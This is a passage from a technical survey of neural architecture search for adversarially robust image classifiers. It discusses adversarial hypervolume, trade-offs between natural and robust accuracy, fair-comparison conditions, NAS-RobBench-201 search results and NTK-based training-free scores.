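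The reference point therefore has to come from a requirement, such as the lowest accuracies an application can accept, and has to be the same for every method compared. Readers also need the individual accuracies to recompute the area from a different reference point. *VanillaBench* reports natural and robust accuracy separately, arguing that any single number hides information.

Researchers in this area also treat small differences as real. NADAR is on the Pareto front because its natural accuracy is 0.31 percentage points higher than that of ARNAS, a difference of 31 of the 10,000 test images. Retraining the networks could easily reverse that.

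### Adversarial hypervolume

Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't show what happens at smaller budgets. *Adversarial hypervolume* applies the same idea of area to a single network and looks at the whole range. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, start with the network's margin on an image, here the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. They count a negative margin as zero. For each perturbation size $z$, an attack looks for the smallest margin it can reach:

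$$F(z) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le z}\ \max\Big(0,\ p_y(x+\delta) - \max_{i \neq y} p_i(x+\delta)\Big)$$

This curve can only fall as $z$ grows. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under it, with the budget rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Guo, Gong and colleagues approximate it by averaging $F$ over $N = 10$ equally spaced budgets, then average over the test images:

$$AH = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} F\Big(\frac{i\,\epsilon}{N}\Big)$$

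Suppose that a network's margins on an image are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 at budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels, for an average of 0.425. A second network has margins of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, for an average of 0.16. The second network has the lower average, but it still labels the image correctly at the full budget of 8 levels, and the first does not. Average margin and accuracy at the full budget can therefore rank networks in opposite orders.

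Adversarial hypervolume and robust accuracy ranked networks differently in experiments by Guo, Gong and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 with a TRADES loss and a budget that grew during training, and repeated the test with ten random seeds. Its adversarial hypervolume averaged 0.463, higher than the 0.429 and 0.364 of two published networks of the same design, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 55.4%, about two points lower than both. They report that both differences are statistically significant. A much larger wide ResNet had a higher robust accuracy than their ResNet-18, at 72.35%, but a lower adversarial hypervolume, at 0.429.

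Confidence explains much of the disagreement between robust accuracy and adversarial hypervolume. In one experiment, leaving out synthetic training images lowered robust accuracy from 54.70% to 40.84% but raised adversarial hypervolume from 0.462 to 0.563. The researchers suspect that the network had become overconfident, and conclude that a comparison needs both measures.

The formula also shows that the adversarial hypervolume rewards confidence. With two classes and scores of 2 and 1, the margin is 0.46. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises it to 0.9999 without changing the prediction. If the scores are very large, $F$ becomes 1 wherever the network is still right and 0 elsewhere, so the adversarial hypervolume becomes the average robust accuracy over the ten budgets. Reporting that average directly would cover the range of budgets without rewarding confidence.

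The measure also leaves out unaltered images, so it cannot replace natural accuracy. Because it depends on a gradient-based attack, gradient masking can inflate it.

### A point or a curve?

The front from the ARNAS comparison has one point for each network, after one kind of training. Training a single network repeatedly with different weights on the natural and adversarial losses can also produce a curve.

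Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, traced such a curve. Their training combines the natural loss with three adversarial losses, one for PGD and two for attacks that warp or rotate the image. At each step, it picks the weights that make the weighted losses as equal as possible while the weighted adversarial losses add up to a target $r$. A higher target moves weight from natural to adversarial loss. On CIFAR-10, retraining with four targets gave these results, with accuracy under PGD averaged over several attack strengths:

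| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 3.5$ | 82.64% | 53.73% |
| $r = 3.7$ | 79.69% | 58.70% |
| $r = 4.0$ | 71.68% | 63.28% |
| $r = 4.2$ | 61.53% | 65.19% |
| Equal weights | 56.39% | 64.11% |

Raising $r$ from 3.5 to 3.7 adds 5 points of accuracy under attack and loses 3 points of natural accuracy. Raising it from 4.0 to 4.2 adds only 2 points under attack and loses 10 points of natural accuracy. Equal weights do worse on both measures than $r = 4.2$, but testing the new method at only one other point on the curve would not have revealed this.

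ARNAS has 0.3 points less natural accuracy than NADAR and 2.2 points more accuracy under AutoAttack. In the TRADES experiments by Ye and colleagues, raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowered one fixed architecture's natural accuracy by 0.7 points and raised its robust accuracy by 2.0 points. A difference of this size between two networks may therefore mean that one architecture is better, or only that the same training balanced the two losses differently in each. Training each architecture with several loss weights would distinguish these explanations. If the resulting curves of natural against robust accuracy crossed, the better architecture would depend on how much natural accuracy a user is willing to give up.

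### What a fair comparison controls

To attribute an accuracy gain to architecture, a researcher needs to compare networks with similar parameter counts and FLOPs, train them all with the same recipe over several random seeds, and choose the final checkpoint without using the test images.

The ARNAS comparison meets few of these conditions. ARNAS uses over one and a half times the compute of any other network in the comparison, and the difference from the hand-designed networks is much larger. ResNet-18 is listed with 11.2 million parameters but only 38 million FLOPs, so it uses each parameter about three times per image, compared with about 280 times for ARNAS. This version of ResNet-18 probably shrinks the image in its first layers, as designs for larger photographs do, which would be a serious handicap on 32 × 32 pixel images.

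The comparison also appears to understate NADAR's size. It lists 4.4 million parameters, which counts only the added cells, while the network with its backbone has about 50 million. Correcting this makes the ARNAS result more impressive, because the ARNAS network is more robust under AutoAttack at a tenth the size.

Ou and colleagues say that all the networks in the ARNAS comparison had identical adversarial training, but NADAR's accuracies match those in its own paper, so they may have copied the figures from there. Training affects accuracy a good deal. AdvRush reached 87.3% natural accuracy in its own paper but 85.59% in the ARNAS comparison, and the higher figure would put it on the Pareto front. DenseNet-121 reached 82.7% in the RobNet experiments and 85.95% in the ARNAS comparison.

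The ARNAS accuracies come from single runs, and the paper doesn't include a rule for choosing the checkpoint. Accuracy under attack varies between epochs, so picking the best epoch on the test images, as Ye and colleagues did for ExGrad, inflates the reported accuracy with chance variation. Choosing the epoch on held-out training images avoids this problem.

Other robust searches each meet some of the conditions for a fair comparison. The RobNet comparison with DenseNet-121 matched both network size and training recipe. NADAR's results include the variation between runs. The NERO-Net test used a fixed recipe, repeated runs and AutoAttack, but its two networks differed greatly in size. Wu and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to meeting all the conditions. It uses one recipe and three seeds for every architecture, and users can select designs of equal size from it.

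It also helps to know each architecture's natural accuracy under ordinary training, because some of the accuracy that robust networks appear to lose is due to differences in architecture. According to *VanillaBench*, robust CIFAR-10 networks for the 8/255 budget are on average 12.0 points less accurate on natural images than the best ordinary network, but 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of matching architecture. Only about half of the matches in its four rankings are exact, but the CIFAR-10 gap is nearly the same, 7.9 points, when only exact matches are counted.

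### Public leaderboards in 2026

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the main public ranking, tests every submitted network with AutoAttack to reduce evaluation errors. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence, and records the best known robust accuracy alongside the AutoAttack figure.

Which CIFAR-10 network is best depends on which of the two measures is used. In April 2026, RobustBench ranked the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 73.71% on both measures. MeanSparse, ranked second, is the same network with an added operation that removes small variations in its internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that replaced this operation with a smoother one when computing gradients. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, uses the AutoAttack results and so lists MeanSparse as the most robust.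 On CIFAR-100, the order of the top two networks also depends on the measure.

*VanillaBench* dates the ranking's newest entries to 2024, and the ranking has changed little since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10. It uses a shortened AutoAttack, without FAB and on a quarter of the test images, which gives accuracies about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Small differences between papers can therefore come from the version of AutoAttack.

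A leaderboard rank is also a poor guide to architecture, because entries differ in their training data. The CIFAR-100 ranking shows how much each can matter:

| Network | Synthetic training images | Natural accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 1 million | 56.87% | 28.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 62.41% | 32.06% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 63.56% | 34.64% |
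| WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 72.58% | 38.77% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The first three rows come from one paper and the last two from another, so networks within each group are comparable. With 1 million images, going from the smallest network to the largest adds 6.1 points of robust accuracy. Keeping WideResNet-28-10 and switching to the second paper's recipe adds 6.7 points. The ranking's extra-data column does not count synthetic images, which only the notes mention. All 38 networks on the CIFAR-100 list use hand-designed architectures, so the list offers no direct comparison with searched architectures.

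## How much does a search gain from using both losses?

A search needs both losses only if they rank architectures differently. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, NAS-RobBench-201, partly to test this on a whole search space. They trained each of its 6,466 architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which contains photographs in 120 categories shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. On each dataset they trained for 50 epochs on images attacked with PGD-7 at 8/255, using three random seeds. They then measured natural accuracy, accuracy under FGSM and PGD-20 at 3/255 and 8/255, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A search can look up these accuracies instead of training networks, which takes about 1.8 GPU hours per run, so researchers can repeat a search a hundred times and average the results.

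### How closely the two accuracies agree

Spearman's coefficient is 1 if two rankings put the architectures in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.985 between natural accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so the two rankings are almost the same.

The results are very different when the same architectures are trained ordinarily. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tabulated how well ordinarily trained versions of all 6,466 resist several attacks, and in that table the coefficient between natural accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is only 0.322. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) notes that strong attacks push the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks close to zero, which makes the data uninformative. The ranking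 then depends on tiny differences in accuracy.

Because both tables cover the same architectures, Wu and colleagues could also check which measurements predict accuracy under PGD after adversarial training:

| Measurement on CIFAR-10 | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Natural accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Natural accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 |
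| FGSM accuracy after ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training | 0.382 |

Natural accuracy after ordinary training is a better predictor than accuracy under either attack on the same networks. NERO-Net's evolved network beat its starting network under FGSM but did worse under AutoAttack at 8/255 after adversarial training. Natural accuracy after ordinary training would have predicted the final order, since Valentim and colleagues measured 95.6% for the starting network and 93.5% for the evolved one. This is only one pair of networks, and they differ greatly in size.

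The two accuracies probably agree because both depend on how much a network can compute. Wu and colleagues grouped the architectures by how many of the cell's six connections carry nothing, and picked the most robust one in each group:

| Connections carrying nothing | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% |
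| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% |

Both accuracies are lower in architectures with fewer connections. The ten architectures with the highest average robust accuracy mostly use the larger convolution, 3 × 3, on every connection except the direct one from the cell's input to its output, where a skip connection works best. The ranking by robust accuracy is similar across the three datasets, which suggests that a search on small images can find designs for larger tasks.

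The clearest conflict in the benchmark is between robust accuracy and accuracy on images of altered contrast, rather than between the two losses. These accuracies have a correlation of about −0.57, whereas robust accuracy correlates at 0.91 or more with accuracy on 14 kinds of corrupted image, such as blurred or noisy ones.

### What a coefficient of 0.985 can hide

A search only needs to rank the best architectures correctly, and they have little influence on a coefficient calculated over thousands. If $d$ is the difference between an architecture's two ranks and $n$ is the number of architectures, Spearman's coefficient is

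$$1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose two rankings of the 6,466 architectures agree everywhere except in the top 100, where one is the reverse of the other. The sum of $d^2$ is then 333,300, and the coefficient is 0.99999. Reversing the top 1,000 lowers it only to 0.993, still above the 0.985 that Wu and colleagues measured. Two rankings can therefore have a coefficient of 0.985 and still disagree completely about which architecture is best.

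Wu and colleagues found that the natural and robust rankings match well among the weaker architectures but less well among the stronger ones, and they cite this as a reason to search on robust accuracy. How much this disagreement matters depends on how far apart the best architectures are in accuracy, which the rank correlation coefficient doesn't measure.

### Searching on one accuracy or the other

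To measure the difference, Wu and colleagues ran three search algorithms on the benchmark with different selection criteria. Local search starts from one architecture, checks the designs that differ from it in a single operation, moves to the best of them and repeats. Regularised evolution is an evolutionary search that discards the oldest members of its population. Random search keeps the best of a random sample. Each run could look up 150 architectures, about 2% of the benchmark, and the table gives averages over 100 runs on CIFAR-10. The last three rows are for comparison:

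| Search | Criterion | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | Natural accuracy | 79.6% | 47.8% |
| Local search | PGD accuracy | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Regularised evolution | Natural accuracy | 79.1% | 47.6% |
| Regularised evolution | PGD accuracy | 78.9% | 47.8% |
| Random search | Natural accuracy | 77.9% | 47.0% |
| Random search | PGD accuracy | 77.1% | 47.1% |
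| AdvRush | Natural loss and curvature | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | Natural loss | 33.2% | 21.3% |
| Architecture with the best average robust accuracy | None | 79.4% | 48.2% |

When local search selected architectures by PGD accuracy instead of natural accuracy, their robust accuracy rose by 0.3 points and their natural accuracy fell by 0.2. Selecting by FGSM accuracy gave the same results as selecting by PGD accuracy, so the stronger PGD attack had no advantage for local search. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the criterion. When both algorithms selected by PGD accuracy, local search beat random search by 2.3 points of natural accuracy and 1.0 point of PGD accuracy.

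In this space, the architecture with the best average robust accuracy is only 0.4 points better under PGD than the one found by a search that ignored attacks. Even a perfect joint objective could therefore gain only about 0.4 points over searching for natural accuracy alone, and it would lose about 0.2 points of natural accuracy. In the ARNAS ablation, MGDA gained 2.2 points over a plain sum of the losses, more than five times the gain possible here.

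The benchmark does not test MGDA or any other way of combining the losses, since each of the three algorithms used a single accuracy. Its searches also had the accuracy of a fully trained network for every candidate, whereas a real search relies on noisy estimates from short training or shared weights. If natural and adversarial loss give noisy estimates of nearly the same ranking, using both could help by averaging out errors, even where the two hardly conflict. That might explain why NADAR's condition on natural loss raised both accuracies, although nobody has tested this.

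DARTS and AdvRush both did far worse than random search, which shows how little the objective matters when the search fails. AdvRush, which adds a curvature penalty to DARTS, had natural accuracy 25 points higher than DARTS, but this is weak evidence about the penalty because neither search worked. Wu and colleagues used the simplest version of DARTS, without look-ahead, and its known tendency to choose skip connections is a likely cause of the poor results. Skip connections do well at one position in this cell, but a cell made mostly of them computes very little.

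The search space is also small, because every candidate has the same overall layout and number of filters, and only six connections vary. Wu and colleagues mention that they did not cover transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks for images. Natural and robust accuracy could diverge more in a space that allows different depths, widths or filter ratios.

### After ordinary training, the criterion matters more

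Jung and colleagues ran similar searches on their own table, with up to 300 lookups per run, and tested the results at an attack budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Local search on natural accuracy found networks with 94.65% natural accuracy, 41.17% accuracy under PGD and 18.74% under APGD, the version of PGD with an automatic step size. Local search on FGSM accuracy found networks with 93.86%, 48.27% and 23.18%, a gain of 7.1 points under PGD and 4.4 under APGD, and a loss of 0.8 points of natural accuracy.

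That is a far better trade-off than in NAS-RobBench-201, but these networks had no adversarial training and would have almost no accuracy under attack at 8/255. The weak correlation between the two tables suggests that adversarial training would remove much of the advantage. A gain from searching on accuracy under attack may therefore not hold for a kind of training other than the one used in the search.

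### The larger DARTS space

Nobody has trained every design in the DARTS space, so the evidence there comes from comparing the networks that different searches found. Feng and colleagues put searches for natural accuracy and for robustness side by side on CIFAR-10, after PGD-7 adversarial training:

| Network | What the search used | Parameters | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
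| DARTS | Natural loss | 3.3 million | 85.17% | 50.45% | 46.79% |
| PDARTS | Natural loss | 3.4 million | 85.37% | 51.32% | 48.52% |
| RobNet | PGD accuracy | 5.6 million | 85.00% | 52.09% | 48.56% |
| RACL | Natural loss and Lipschitz bound | 3.6 million | 83.97% | 52.18% | 48.59% |
| DSRNA | Natural loss and robustness bound | 2.0 million | 80.93% | 49.11% | 44.87% |
| Training-free search | Score on untrained weights | 3.4 million | 85.60% | 52.75% | 49.97% |

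RobNet and RACL are less than 0.1 points ahead of PDARTS under AutoAttack, although the PDARTS search did not include attacks. DARTS and PDARTS used the same search criterion and still differ by 1.7 points. Under PGD-20, a less strict test, RobNet and RACL lead PDARTS by 0.8 and 0.9 points.

Three other networks did better in the ARNAS comparison, which lists the same accuracies for DenseNet-121 and so probably uses the same training recipe. Accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than PDARTS's by 0.8 points for AdvRush, 1.9 for NADAR and 4.1 for ARNAS. But NADAR has about fifteen times as many parameters as PDARTS, and ARNAS uses 2.3 times as much compute. Among networks of about the same size, searches that considered robustness gained between 0 and 1.5 points over PDARTS. Confirming differences this small would take several training runs per network.

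### A mixed kernel for the two losses

Wu and colleagues also looked for a property of an untrained network that limits both kinds of error. They consider training on the fixed mixture $(1-\beta)\,L_{nat}(\omega) + \beta\,L_{adv}(\omega)$. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, a tool for studying extremely wide networks. The weights of such a network hardly move from their random starting values during training, so its output $f$ changes almost linearly with the weights. The kernel compares two images through the gradients of the output at the starting weights:

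$$k(x_i, x_j) = \big\langle \nabla_\omega f(x_i),\ \nabla_\omega f(x_j) \big\rangle$$

It measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for the other. The exact definition takes the limit as the number of units in each layer goes to infinity.

Write $\hat{x}$ for an attacked version of $x$. A step on the mixed loss uses the gradient at $x$ with weight $1-\beta$ and the gradient at $\hat{x}$ with weight $\beta$. Multiplying out the product of two such mixtures gives the mixed kernel:

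$$K_{all} = (1-\beta)^2 K + \beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar{K} + \bar{K}^{\top}\big) + \beta^2 \hat{K}$$

Each term is a table with one row and one column per training image. $K$ compares natural images with each other, $\bar{K}$ compares natural images with attacked ones, and $\hat{K}$ compares attacked images with each other.

The linear classifier with two features gives a small example. For a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself. The natural input is $(1, 0.1)$ and the attack moves it to $(0.8, -0.1)$. The three kinds of term are therefore 1.01, 0.79 and 0.65, and with $\beta = 1/2$ the mixed kernel is

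$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1.01) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.79 + 0.79) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.65) = 0.81$$

This is the squared length of $(0.9, 0)$, the average of the two inputs. The second feature contributes nothing because the attack reverses it exactly, so the two losses cancel there.

The theorem bounds the natural error of the trained network. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most

$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^{\top} K_{all}^{-1}\, y}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/q)}{N}}$$

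where $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of training images, $y$ the list of their labels (+1 or −1), and $q$ the allowed probability that the bound fails. The robust error has the same bound with a different kernel:

$$\tilde{K}_{all} = (1-\beta)^2 \hat{K} + \beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar{K}_2 + \bar{K}_2^{\top}\big) + \beta^2 \hat{K}_2$$

Here each natural image is replaced by an attacked one, and each attacked image by one attacked twice. So $\bar{K}_2$ compares images attacked once with images attacked twice, and $\hat{K}_2$ compares twice-attacked images with each other. The second attack starts where the first ended, so it can move an image outside the original budget. In the example it reaches $(0.6, -0.3)$, and the kernel for robust error is 0.53. A smaller kernel gives a larger bound, so the main term is about 24% larger for robust error than for natural error.

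The quantity $y^{\top}K_{all}^{-1}y$ is at most $N$ divided by the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, so a larger eigenvalue gives a smaller bound. A search can compute this eigenvalue without training. After this simplification, the main term is $L$ divided by the square root of the eigenvalue, which does not necessarily shrink as the training set grows. The eigenvalue may help to rank architectures, but it predicts their actual error poorly.

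The theorem requires a network wider than a threshold that depends on the data and the depth. It applies to two-class problems with images scaled to the same length, and to searches over activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this linear regime cannot fully explain the success of practical networks, because the internal features of those networks change considerably during training.

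### Searches that train nothing

Wu and colleagues found that, on their benchmark, kernels computed from attacked images ranked the architectures better than the natural kernel did. The correlation was higher for accuracies measured at larger budgets. Kernels made with FGSM images generally did better than those made with PGD images. They tested the natural, attacked and twice-attacked kernels separately, but did not directly test the mixed kernel in the theorem.

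They also ran four existing search methods that don't require training. KNAS estimates the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel from 50 images, which they attacked with PGD for this test. Its architecture reached 76.7% natural accuracy and 47.2% under PGD at 8/255. Random search on PGD accuracy reached 77.1% and 47.1%, so KNAS did about as well as picking the best of 150 adversarially trained networks, which would take about 275 GPU hours to train once each. EigenNAS, which uses the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, and NASWOT, which compares how the units of an untrained network respond to different images, both reached 76.6% and 47.1%. Their other accuracies are also identical, so they probably chose the same architecture. The fourth method, NASI, did much worse, with 66.6% and 37.9%.

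Feng and colleagues built a score for robustness alone, in three steps:

1. Kernel theory bounds the adversarial loss after training by the initial adversarial loss multiplied by a factor that falls as the smallest eigenvalue of the attacked kernel rises.
2. To avoid running attacks, they replace the initial adversarial loss with AdvRush's curvature measure, taken from untrained weights.
3. They replace the attacked kernel's eigenvalue with the negative of the natural kernel's, because they found that the natural eigenvalue goes with higher natural accuracy but lower robust accuracy.

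The training-free search in the table above drew 1,000 random designs from the DARTS space and kept the one with the best score, which took 0.017 GPU days. The chosen design has the same number of parameters as PDARTS and uses nearly the same compute, but its natural accuracy is 0.2 points higher and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.5 points higher.

The third step conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues. In NAS-RobBench-201, the rankings by natural and robust accuracy correlate at 0.985, so any score that correlates above about 0.17 with one must correlate positively with the other. Feng and colleagues reward a small natural eigenvalue, while KNAS rewards a large one. Both found reasonable architectures, so the curvature measure may account for most of the newer score's success, or the relation between eigenvalue and accuracy may differ between the two search spaces.

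Jung and colleagues calculated curvature for all 6,466 architectures, along with the size of the Jacobian, which one version of DSRNA uses. Both measures ranked the networks' robustness well for small attack budgets but not for larger ones, particularly under APGD. The networks had ordinary training, so accuracies near zero could explain part of the failure. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) used the same table to test a wider set of training-free scores. According to Feng and colleagues, it showed that some scores designed for natural accuracy also work for robustness, as one would expect if the rankings by natural accuracy and by robustness mostly agree.

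### How much does the architecture matter?

Architectures can differ widely in robustness even if the joint objective brings only a small gain. Jung and colleagues compared the 408 designs with exactly two 3 × 3 convolutions and no 1 × 1 convolutions, which all have the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, the designs' average accuracies under attack ranged from 21% to 40%. The best designs place the convolutions one after another, and none of them has a convolution on the direct connection from input to output. The best adversarially trained designs use a skip connection there.

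Ordinary training can also give a misleading picture of which families of networks are robust. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared hand-designed networks with searched ones that had no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 10 steps of PGD, they found:

| Network | Design | Natural accuracy | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 93.48% | 52.43% | 24.27% |
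| DenseNet-169 | By hand | 94.74% | 53.53% | 26.21% |
| DARTS | Searched | 97.03% | 58.53% | 7.09% |
| PDARTS | Searched | 97.12% | 58.67% | 9.31% |
| NSGA-Net | Searched | 96.94% | 66.08% | 11.10% |

The searched networks mostly did better than the hand-designed ones under FGSM but clearly worse under PGD. On ImageNet, the hand-designed networks did better under every attack. Devaguptapu and colleagues scored each network by the harmonic mean of its natural and PGD accuracies. The best hand-designed network scored 41.1 and the best searched one 19.9. NERO-Net later used a related, weighted score. Devaguptapu and colleagues also combined three small networks built from randomly chosen DARTS cells into one classifier, and report that this raised accuracy under PGD by nearly 12%.

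The PGD results may overstate robustness. Hou and Liu measured 0% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, and Valentim and colleagues measured 0% under PGD-20 for a version of NSGA-Net. An accuracy of 24% therefore suggests that ten steps of PGD failed to find adversarial examples for many images, perhaps because of gradient masking. The order changes after adversarial training. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.8% for DARTS, 48.5% for PDARTS, 43.2% for ResNet-18 and 47.5% for DenseNet-121.

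Depth and width also affect robustness, but a much larger network may be only slightly more robust. Gambella and colleagues note that WideResNet-28-10 has 3.27 times as many parameters as ResNet-18 but gains only about 5% in robust accuracy. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also finds the wider network only slightly more robust under TRADES. In the same study, both networks were most robust when the largest second derivative of the activation function, a measure of how sharply it bends, was between 4 and 10. The distribution of parameters across a network may matter as much as their number. Valentim and colleagues describe work by Huang and others suggesting that a wide ResNet can become more robust with fewer layers and filters in its last stage. This is consistent with ARNAS, which benefited from not doubling the filters in its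 last third.

Differences in training can be mistaken for differences in architecture. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) reports how stable predictions were for simple fully connected networks of various widths, trained without adversarial training on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, stability rose with width. In separate experiments, training stopped when a network reached 99% training accuracy, which took narrow networks up to seven epochs and the widest only two. The shorter training reduced the measured stability of the widest networks. When every network trained for seven epochs, stability rose with width across the whole range.

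*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compared a ResNet-50 with a 70-layer wide ResNet. Changing the adversarial training settings affected the shape of the decision boundary more than changing the architecture did, but both effects were much smaller than the difference between adversarial and ordinary training. These results are only indirect evidence about accuracy, and they cover only two related designs.

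How a supernet is trained can matter more than which of its networks is chosen. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) built a supernet containing about $2 \times 10^{19}$ networks of different depths and widths, and used the largest to teach the smaller ones. When they picked smaller networks at random in each training step, most ended up much less accurate and less robust than a separately trained ResNet-50. When they instead let the width vary first, then the depth, and finally the number of filters inside each block, natural accuracy rose by 13% and robustness by 14% over random picking.

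To search the supernet, Mousavi and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 of the supernet's networks to predict natural and robust accuracy, and ran an evolutionary search with natural accuracy, robust accuracy and compute as objectives. The predictions were off by about 0.7 points on average for both accuracies. This error is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the best architecture in NAS-RobBench-201 and the one found by searching on natural accuracy alone.
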